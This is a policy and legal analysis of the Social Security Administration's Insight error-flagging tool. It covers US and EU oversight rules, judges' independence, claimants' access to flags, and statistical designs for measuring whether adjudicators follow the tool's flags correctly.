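Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put these practices in place or stop using the AI. Limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations.

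The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify some commercial AI products without listing every use, but requires them to report each high-impact use individually. An agency that used a commercial office chatbot to check draft denials would therefore have to consider whether the purpose of the chatbot's output made that use high-impact.

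These duties would help Ms. Reyes only a little. Monitoring might show that judges dismiss many correct age flags, but only if someone checks dismissed flags against the evidence. An agency can meet the appeals requirement through its existing process, and Ms. Reyes can already go to the Appeals Council. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so she probably could not challenge the denial by arguing that SSA had failed to follow it.

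Reporting on compliance is also incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about managing risk. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* reports an established appeals process for 16 of 445 uses labelled high-impact, and no answer about appeals for 317. Some of those 317 may have a process, but the public cannot check without an answer.

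### What SSA can require of its judges

Administrative law judges are agency employees, but federal law gives them more independence than most staff. An agency can discipline or remove one only if a separate body, the Merit Systems Protection Board, finds good cause after a hearing. This protection may be weaker than it looks, because the Justice Department announced in February 2025 that it considered the restrictions on removal unconstitutional and would no longer defend them in court.

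Decisional independence means that a judge can find facts and decide a case without pressure to reach a particular result, but the judge must still follow the agency's law and policy. The leading case on the limits of agency supervision is *Nash v. Bowen*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1989. Simon Nash, an SSA judge, challenged several practices the agency had introduced to deal with its backlog and make decisions more consistent.

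The court allowed SSA to review judges' work for compliance with law and policy, as long as the review did not directly interfere with "live" decisions outside the normal appeals process. It also accepted reasonable production goals. But the court said pressing judges to grant fewer claims would clearly infringe their independence. Nash lost because the trial court had found that SSA's figures on award rates did not amount to such pressure, and the appeals court accepted that finding.

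The limit in *Nash* on interference with live decisions is the hardest for error-flagging tools to meet, because Insight can check a draft before the judge signs it. *Nash* concerned people who reviewed judges' work, so the ruling does not directly address software. A court would probably look at what the judge has to do after receiving a flag.

A rule that judges must read the tool's report leaves the decision to them. So does a rule that they must also give a short reason for dismissing a flag, though this takes more time. Both rules seem compatible with *Nash*, especially if the checks cover awards and denials equally. In 2015, another appeals court rejected the judges' union's challenge to an annual case target. The union argued that the target affected how judges decided cases, but the court treated the dispute mainly as one about working conditions. SSA could similarly argue that the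 time it takes to answer flags is mainly a matter of working conditions.

A rule that prevents the judge from signing until the flag disappears would be much harder to defend. SSA can require the judge to apply the medical-vocational rule for Ms. Reyes's age, because that is a question of law. Deciding whether she was born in 1969 or 1971 means weighing evidence, which is the judge's job. Forcing the judge to accept the stored date would have produced the right result for Ms. Reyes, but the wrong one for a claimant whose record contained a clerical error.

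Using the tool only on awards would raise a different concern, that judges are being pressured to deny claims. SSA's early rule that writers run Insight on fully favorable decisions does not by itself amount to such pressure. A judge would have a stronger case if managers also used the flags to discourage awards, because that would resemble the pressure on award rates that the court warned about in *Nash*.

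### Flag data in performance ratings

Federal civil service law exempts administrative law judges from the performance appraisals that apply to most federal employees. The Social Security Administration therefore could not count a judge's dismissal of an age flag in an annual rating, whether or not the flag was correct. Rating judges on how they respond to flags would also give them a personal reason to accept doubtful ones.

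Flag data could still affect judges in other ways. The agency can offer training, and a manager can discuss a repeated legal mistake. At the extreme, SSA might try to use a judge's record of dismissed flags to show good cause for discipline. In a 1984 case about judges' low productivity, the Merit Systems Protection Board was not satisfied with SSA's figures because they did not account for differences between cases. Raw flag counts would have the same defect, since a judge whose cases often involve conflicting records would have good reason to dismiss more flags than a colleague with simpler cases.

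Decision writers do not have this exemption, so SSA has more freedom to use flag data when rating them. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reports that usage data for individual hearing-office users became available in a reportable format in April 2018. The audit describes both these data and SSA's planned count of decisions changed after a flag as ways to evaluate the tool, not its users.

Using Insight's data to rate staff could change the tool's legal classification. Vought also lists performance management and promotion of federal employees among the purposes presumed high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. Insight might then be high-impact because of its effect on staff, even if its effect on claims did not meet the test.

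### Exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk and regulates them more strictly. These include software that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, and software that helps judicial authorities apply the law to facts. An EU benefits agency using a tool like Insight would first have to ask whether checking a draft decision counts as evaluating eligibility. A check on the claimant's age group might count, because age can determine whether she qualifies.

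Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify by meeting any one of four conditions. Two concern narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, and the other two are more relevant to error-flagging.

The exemption covers improving the result of a completed human activity, and the Act's introduction gives the example of software that improves the wording of a document. A flag on a mistyped date is close to that example if the date has no effect on the result. The age flag is different because accepting it would turn a denial into an award. It is also doubtful that a draft counts as a completed activity, since the judge has not finished deciding until the decision is signed.

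A provider could argue that a person has already assessed the claim and the tool only helps that person find mistakes. This reading of the condition is reasonable on its own, but it fits poorly with the Act's emphasis that exempt tools should not materially influence outcomes. An agency would be taking a risk if it assumed that the exemption covers every check on a draft.

Another exemption covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions or deviations from those patterns. The system must not be meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act's example is a program that checks whether a teacher's grades deviate from the teacher's usual pattern. A tool that compared a judge's new draft with the judge's earlier decisions could fit this description. The age check would not, because it compares the draft with a legal rule and a birth date.

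If a tool does look for deviations, any change it prompts still needs proper human review. The judge who dismissed the age flag reached the wrong conclusion but did consider the evidence. A judge who accepts every flag without reading it isn't really reviewing anything, even if the agency's instructions require review. But Article 6(3) refers mainly to what a system is "intended" to do, so poor practice in one office may not change the system's classification.

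None of these exemptions applies to a listed system that carries out *profiling*. The Act takes its definition from EU data protection law, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, behavior or performance at work. Calculating Ms. Reyes's age from her birth date is probably not profiling, but using her medical file to predict how long she could stand probably is. Officials can also be profiled, so a tool that assessed a particular judge's work by comparing decisions over time might lose the exemption that otherwise seemed to fit it best.

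A provider that claims an exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market or into use.

The EU's Court of Justice considered routine reliance on software under a different law in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which concerned credit scores that a company calculated automatically and passed to lenders. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender formally made the final choice. A flag differs from a score that largely determines whether someone gets a loan, but the judgment shows that software is not always merely advisory when a human makes the final decision.

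### Human oversight and the new dates

If a tool is high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the tool's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), interpret that output and disregard it. Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

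Article 14 protects the judge's power to dismiss the flag about Ms. Reyes's age, but it does not set a minimum time for reviewing each flag or ensure that the judge uses the power correctly. An agency could argue that a trained judge with an override button provides oversight, but experiments and field studies show that people with this power still make mistakes. The agency would have a stronger case for compliance if it had evidence that judges have enough time to check flags and access to the documents behind them.

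These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. The new date is December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefit decisions, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. As of October 2026, an EU benefits agency does not yet have to comply with Article 14, although it may already have duties under data protection and administrative law.

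### Can claimants find out about a dismissed flag?

The decision Ms. Reyes receives explains why she lost but need not mention the tool. In the United States, her access to the tool's flag depends partly on whether the flag is part of the case record.

The record of a hearing contains the testimony, exhibits and other papers on which the judge must base the decision. A flag is a comment on a draft, so SSA could reasonably treat it as an internal working note. The birth date behind the flag, however, is evidence about the claim. If the judge had used a stored birth date to deny benefits, Ms. Reyes would have a strong argument that the date belonged in the record and that she should have had a chance to dispute it. She has a weaker claim to the dismissed flag because the judge did not rely on it.

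She could also request the flag under the Freedom of Information Act. SSA might refuse by invoking *deliberative privilege*, which protects internal advice and discussion before a decision. The privilege generally does not cover purely factual material, so SSA might have to release the birth date but not a comment that the draft applied the wrong rule. The Privacy Act gives people access to many records about themselves and has no general exemption for deliberation. But it covers only records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or number, so access could depend on how SSA stores the flags. Even if she obtained the flag, she probably could not question the judge about it, because courts rarely allow questions about how an official reached a decision unless there is strong evidence of bad faith.

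SSA's entry for *INSIGHT* in the federal data catalogue marks the tool's dataset as non-public and gives a standard list of possible reasons, including personal and tax information. These are good reasons not to publish everyone's data, but they do not determine whether a claimant can see a flag about her own case.

The National Academy of Social Insurance recommends that SSA explain publicly how it uses AI to review benefit applications. Its task force included claimants' representatives, union officials and people from technology companies. Ms. Reyes would learn from a public explanation that SSA uses a tool like this, but not that the tool had found a conflict over her age.

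EU law may not help the claimant much more. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made on the basis of a high-risk system's output. Here the judge decided against the output, so the agency could argue that the right does not apply. The Act also requires agencies to keep the high-risk system logs they control for at least six months. Those logs could help a reviewer find the flag, but the requirement does not give claimants direct access to them.

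The case for disclosure is strong in this example. Ms. Reyes had better information about her age than either the judge or the tool, and she could have resolved the conflict by sending her birth certificate. Disclosure might also discourage careless dismissals and help claimants without lawyers notice errors worth appealing.

Disclosure would also have drawbacks. Many flags are false, and a claimant could mistake one for an official finding that the decision was wrong. Writers might avoid an optional tool if every early mistake could be used in an appeal. Judges might accept weak flags to avoid defending their dismissal of them, which would make undue deference to the tool more common. Judges and writers also need some freedom to test ideas in a draft and change their minds.

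An agency could protect drafts from disclosure while still telling claimants about disputed facts. SSA already requires a decision's reasoning to reconcile significant inconsistencies. If the judge had written that Ms. Reyes's birth year was 1969 in the case system but 1971 in the clinic record, she could have answered with her birth certificate without seeing the flag. This requirement would not help when a judge dismisses a correct flag as unimportant and gives no reason in the decision. The agency could then keep unresolved flags that might affect the outcome and show them to appeals staff who have finished their own review.

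## How to test whether feedback is followed well

An error-flagging tool's *acceptance rate*, the share of its flags that staff act on, is the easiest figure to collect, but by itself it does not show whether staff respond well. A high rate could mean that the flags are good and staff recognize this, or that staff follow every flag without checking. A low rate could mean that the tool is poor, or that staff ignore a good one.

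Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 flags, of which 800 are correct and 200 are false:

| Office | Correct flags accepted | False flags accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 720 | 80 | 80% |
| C | 640 | 160 | 80% |

Staff in office A make no mistakes. Staff in office C accept correct and false flags at the same rate, so they do no better than if they had accepted the same share of flags at random. They leave 160 real errors in place and act on 160 false flags.

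### Separating good use from deference

An agency therefore needs separate acceptance rates for correct and false flags. It also needs to know how many errors people find that the tool missed, because acceptance rates don't cover drafts without flags.

Each measure requires a comparison with people working unaided, since some of them would have corrected a flagged error anyway. One way to make the comparison is to run the tool on every draft but hide the flags on some of them. The agency then knows which passages the tool would have flagged. Suppose experts later check 500 decisions of each kind:

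| | Flags shown | Flags hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags: errors that people corrected | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| False flags: sound passages that people made wrong | 6 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Errors without a flag: errors that people caught | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

In this invented example, showing the flags produced 50 more corrections. It also led people to wrongly change 5 more correct passages and overlook 5 more of the errors the tool had missed. Those 10 extra mistakes count as harm from undue deference, although chance could easily explain a difference as small as 15 versus 10.

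Worledge and colleagues used similar reasoning in their experiment with law students. They counted both the wrong answers that only aided students accepted and the cases where aided students accepted a correct answer and unaided students got the requirement wrong. Both counts leave out cases where the assistant made no difference. But defects were scarce, and for two of the seven requirements the 204 case reviews in each group contained none, so the trial could not show whether the assistant helped students find defects in those two.

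### Logs and blind re-review

A useful log records each flag, the user's response, the passage before and after that response, and the text the judge finally signed. It should record the response separately from any change in the text, because a user can click "accept" without changing anything.

Glaze and colleagues recommend collecting such data passively, so that the software records what people do and for how long without asking them to enter anything. This requires few resources, but the agency has to plan for it. Before April 2018, managers in SSA's hearing offices could see how often staff ran Insight each day, but according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, someone had to go through web-server logs by hand to find out who had run it.

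Logs record what people did, but not whether they were right. A writer who checks a flag against the file before dismissing it may leave much the same log as one who dismisses it without reading it. Logs also contain claimants' medical details and a detailed record of each employee's day, so the agency should restrict access to them and keep them out of performance ratings.

To learn whether a flag was correct, experts have to read the passage and the evidence without knowing whether the tool flagged the passage or what the adjudicator did. If they could see the flag, they might defer to it, as the adjudicator might have. They also need to read some complete decisions chosen at random, because errors that the tool missed can be anywhere. People who built the tool should not do this work, since they have an interest in the result.

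Expert review takes a lot of time. In the debt collection study, reviewers spent an average of 14 minutes on each case. With three reviewers for each of 188 cases, that comes to more than 130 hours. A disability file would usually take much longer to review.

Experts also disagree, and a simple agreement rate can hide this when errors are rare. On whether the plaintiff had properly documented the balance of the debt, reviewers in the study agreed 92 percent of the time. But most filings passed, and the published figures imply that reviewers would have agreed about 84 percent of the time by chance. A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

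kappa = (0.92 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.50

The reviewers achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance, so Worledge and colleagues added a third reviewer and took the majority answer.

If expert re-review finds that an issued decision wrongly denied benefits, the agency also has a duty to the claimant to reopen the case, not just record the error as data. It should decide how to reopen such cases before the study begins, because without a plan it will have a reason not to look for them.

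### Withholding flags at random

A computer can choose at random which drafts show their flags. If later errors then differ clearly between drafts with and without visible flags, the flags caused the difference. This method measures their effect on real cases under normal workloads. It requires only a small change to the software, and most of the cost is expert review.

Randomizing whole drafts is better than randomizing single flags, because an adjudicator who sees one flag may read the rest of the draft differently. Randomizing adjudicators also prevents habits formed on flagged drafts from affecting work on drafts without flags, but it requires more cases.

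Ms. Reyes's case shows the ethical problem. If the computer hides the flag about her age and the judge signs the denial, she loses benefits even though the agency's software had found the mistake. An agency can defend withholding flags from a new check of unknown quality, since false flags can also harm claimants and nobody yet knows which harm is greater. Once it has good evidence that the check is usually right, withholding a flag that could change the outcome is very hard to justify.

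A safer design delays the flags until the judge has reviewed the draft unaided and the system has saved the result. The flags then appear before the judge signs. Ms. Reyes still benefits from the flags, and the agency learns how the judge responds to them and which errors the judge finds alone. This takes more time on every case, and judges who know that flags are coming may read less carefully at first. The results also apply only to judges who see flags after their own review.

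Another safeguard is to have a second person check every withheld flag before the decision goes out. The agency could also withhold only flags that cannot affect the outcome, such as those on citation format, but people may treat these less seriously than other flags.

Worledge and colleagues avoided the problem by using files from cases the court had already decided. An ethics board confirmed that their study did not need formal approval. A trial on pending benefit claims would probably face closer scrutiny.

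### Staggered introduction across offices

Agencies often introduce software in stages. If they choose at random the order in which offices receive the tool, they can compare offices that have it with offices still waiting, using data from the same month. A policy change that affects every office then does not distort the result.

This design measures the overall effect of introducing the tool, including training and any change in how carefully people read. It does not show which flags helped or how often people followed false ones, unless the agency combines it with expert review. It adds little to the cost of a rollout, but the agency has to collect the same data from every office, including those without the tool.

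SSA came close to having such an experiment when it introduced Insight to hearing offices in stages over a year, partly to avoid overloading its computer systems. However, the first five sites were all in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Washington, DC, and SSA did not track remands in a way that allowed a comparison. It could have learned much more from the same rollout if it had randomized the order of offices and kept better records.

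The ethical objection is weaker here than for withheld flags. Some claimants benefit from the tool later than others, but an agency that cannot introduce it in every office at once has to make some offices wait, and a random order is fair. Prolonging the wait only to gather more data would need a separate justification.

### Test cases with planted errors

Researchers can also insert known errors into copies of closed decisions and ask adjudicators to review them. The researchers flag only some of the planted errors and falsely flag a few sound passages. Because they know every planted error, they can calculate all three measures without spending long working out the right answers.

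The copies should come from real decisions, with identifying details removed. Glaze and colleagues warn that the mock data that agencies use to test software can be slow to create and may not reflect the complexity of real data. Invented decisions would have the same weakness when used to test people.

The main drawbacks are the time experts spend preparing the material and the time adjudicators spend away from real cases. If 100 judges each review 10 test decisions at half an hour per decision, the agency loses 500 hours of their work while claimants wait. People who know they are taking a test may also read more carefully than usual, so the results probably understate how much they defer to the tool in daily work.

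Mixing test decisions into the normal queue would be more realistic. The agency should tell staff that it will do this, even if it doesn't say which decisions are tests, because secret testing could damage their trust in the tool and in management. It must also make sure that no planted error can enter a real claimant's decision.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an agency wants to know whether flags reduce the share of cases that reviewers return for correction from 20 to 15 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real, which statisticians call the test's *power*. It also accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists. The number of cases needed in each group is:

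*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many cases.

This calculation assumes that the computer assigns each case separately. If it assigns adjudicators instead, the agency needs more cases, because those from one adjudicator tend to resemble each other. Thirty cases from one careful judge carry less information than one case from each of 30 judges. If each adjudicator contributes 30 cases and the correlation between cases from the same adjudicator is 0.05, the agency has to multiply the first figure by:

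1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.45

Each group then needs about 2,200 cases from 74 adjudicators. Collecting more cases from each adjudicator is a poor substitute for recruiting more adjudicators. With 300 cases from each, each group would still need 48 adjudicators and more than 14,000 cases.

SSA's appeals office had about 50,000 cases, far more than a test like this would need. About 700 per group would be enough to detect a gap in return rates as large as the one between Insight users and non-users, even with the same allowance for correlation. But analysts chose whether to use the tool, and a larger sample can't correct for that.

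Undue deference is harder to measure than returned cases. Estimating an acceptance rate near 20 percent to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 false flags. If a tool has 86 percent precision, experts have to check nearly 1,800 flags to find that many. A more precise tool is harder to test for undue deference because fewer of its flags are false.

Testing whether people catch errors that the tool misses requires the most expert reading. The agency needs about 290 missed errors in each group to detect whether having the tool reduces the share that people catch from 30 to 20 percent. If the tool misses one error in every ten decisions, experts have to read about 2,900 complete decisions per group to find that many. Planting errors in test decisions makes this much easier. If 50 judges in each group each review 10 test decisions, with two unflagged errors in each decision, each group has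 1,000 missed errors to study. After the same allowance for correlation, these are equivalent to about 500 independent errors.

### Why remands are a late and incomplete test

SSA brought Insight to its hearing offices to reduce remands, so an evaluation should count them, but remands come late. A claimant has about two months to request review, and the Appeals Council then needs time to decide. A remand also shows that the decision was defective, but not whether the claimant should have won. It may take another hearing to find that out, and the average wait for a hearing was 532 days in January 2019. By then, the agency may have changed the tool several times.

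Remands also depend on who appeals, which depends partly on people's circumstances. Ho and colleagues give the example of immigration cases, where detention affects whether a person appeals an order, however flawed the order is.

The tool can change who appeals, so the remand rate can rise even when the number of remands falls. Suppose two groups of adjudicators each issue 1,000 denials. In the group without the tool, 400 claimants appeal and the Council remands 60 cases, or 15 percent of the appeals. In the group with the tool, clearer explanations persuade some claimants with weak cases not to appeal. Only 300 appeal, and the Council remands 48 cases, which is a fifth fewer than in the other group but 16 percent of the appeals.

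An agency can avoid this confusion by dividing remands by all the decisions in each group, not only the appealed ones. This rate would still miss wrong denials that were not remanded because they were better worded. Expert reviewers can find these sooner, with remands as a later check.

### What SSA agreed to measure

In 2019, the SSA Office of the Inspector General recommended that SSA develop metrics to determine whether Insight was achieving its goals. It cited federal standards under which managers should define measurable objectives and keep monitoring results.

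SSA formally responded "We agree" to this and the audit's other two recommendations. In its general comments, it promised to build the systems needed to gather more information about Insight's effectiveness.

SSA had already planned to do much more than count how often staff ran the program. It planned to count the decisions that users changed after a flag, run a survey, and compare decisions written with and without Insight. But the first measure is close to an acceptance rate, and a survey measures opinions. The comparison would have been informative if SSA had decided at random who used Insight, but the audit does not mention such a plan. Neither these measures nor the count of remands that the Inspector General wanted would have shown how often staff followed false flags.

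The Social Security Administration (SSA) had probably closed the recommendations from the Insight audit by early 2021. In a report accompanying its budget for fiscal year 2022, SSA listed older audit recommendations that were still open, and these were not among them. They were also not among the recommendations that SSA had closed but the Inspector General had not, although that list covers only disagreements since the previous year's report. The Inspector General's web page for the audit gives no status. None of these documents shows what SSA did to close the recommendations or whether it collected the promised figures.

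There is some reason to doubt that it did. According to FEDweek, a news site for federal employees, a later Inspector General report examined 45 initiatives in SSA's plans to reduce the hearings backlog and found that all but three lacked sufficient measurements. Insight was part of SSA's 2017 plan, but it could have been one of the three exceptions.

SSA also relied on users to report bad flags, but few did, and SSA did not tell the auditors why. Some users may not have known they could, since 97 of the 274 users (35 percent) answered in the auditors' survey that there was no way to submit feedback. But Insight had a built-in option, and SSA also ran a support mailbox and a message board where users could propose improvements and vote on them. Some users may have missed these options for lack of training, since 44 of the 302 people who answered the survey had received none on the tool.

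User feedback cannot measure undue deference, because someone who believes a false flag and changes the decision doesn't know there is an error to report. A more visible button beside each flag might bring in more reports, but only from people who recognized that a flag was wrong.

### Learning from dismissals

Developers can use dismissals to find where a tool goes wrong. If writers keep dismissing the flag about standing and walking, as in Ms. Reyes's draft, experts can look at the flagged passages and may find a common wording that the program does not recognize. Developers can then add the wording to the rule or use the passages as training examples for the classifier. They should test the new version on other decisions before releasing it, because a looser rule may miss real omissions.

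If adjudicators in one region dismiss a cluster of flags, the check might not account for a court ruling that applies there. Some dismissed flags will be correct but too minor to matter to the office that receives them. Developers should label these separately from false flags, because they can fix the problem by ranking these flags lower or hiding them from that office, without changing how the program reads decisions.

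Automatically retraining the tool to treat every dismissal as a false flag can make it miss real errors, because adjudicators sometimes dismiss correct flags. Suppose a check raises 100 flags, of which 70 are correct and 30 are false. Adjudicators dismiss 27 of the false flags and 28 of the correct ones, so more than half of the 55 dismissals are wrong. If the retrained tool stops raising flags like those 55, it will flag only 42 of the 70 real errors it used to flag.

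The acceptance rate would meanwhile rise from 45 to 100 percent, so the agency would think the tool had improved. But the tool would flag only the errors that adjudicators already accept as errors, and would no longer flag the ones they tend to overlook. If adjudicators were quicker to dismiss correct flags on denials than on awards, the tool would also learn to check denials less strictly.

The mistake would be hard to reverse, because adjudicators can't respond to flags that no longer appear. Each round of automatic retraining would also train the tool to repeat more of the adjudicators' errors.

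Developers can avoid this by having experts review a sample of dismissals for each check, without seeing who dismissed the flag or why, and by training only on the experts' answers. They should include some accepted flags in the sample, since adjudicators accept false ones too. After they stop showing a check's flags to adjudicators, they can keep running it in the background and ask experts to review some of the hidden flags. If many are correct, the developers should restore the check.
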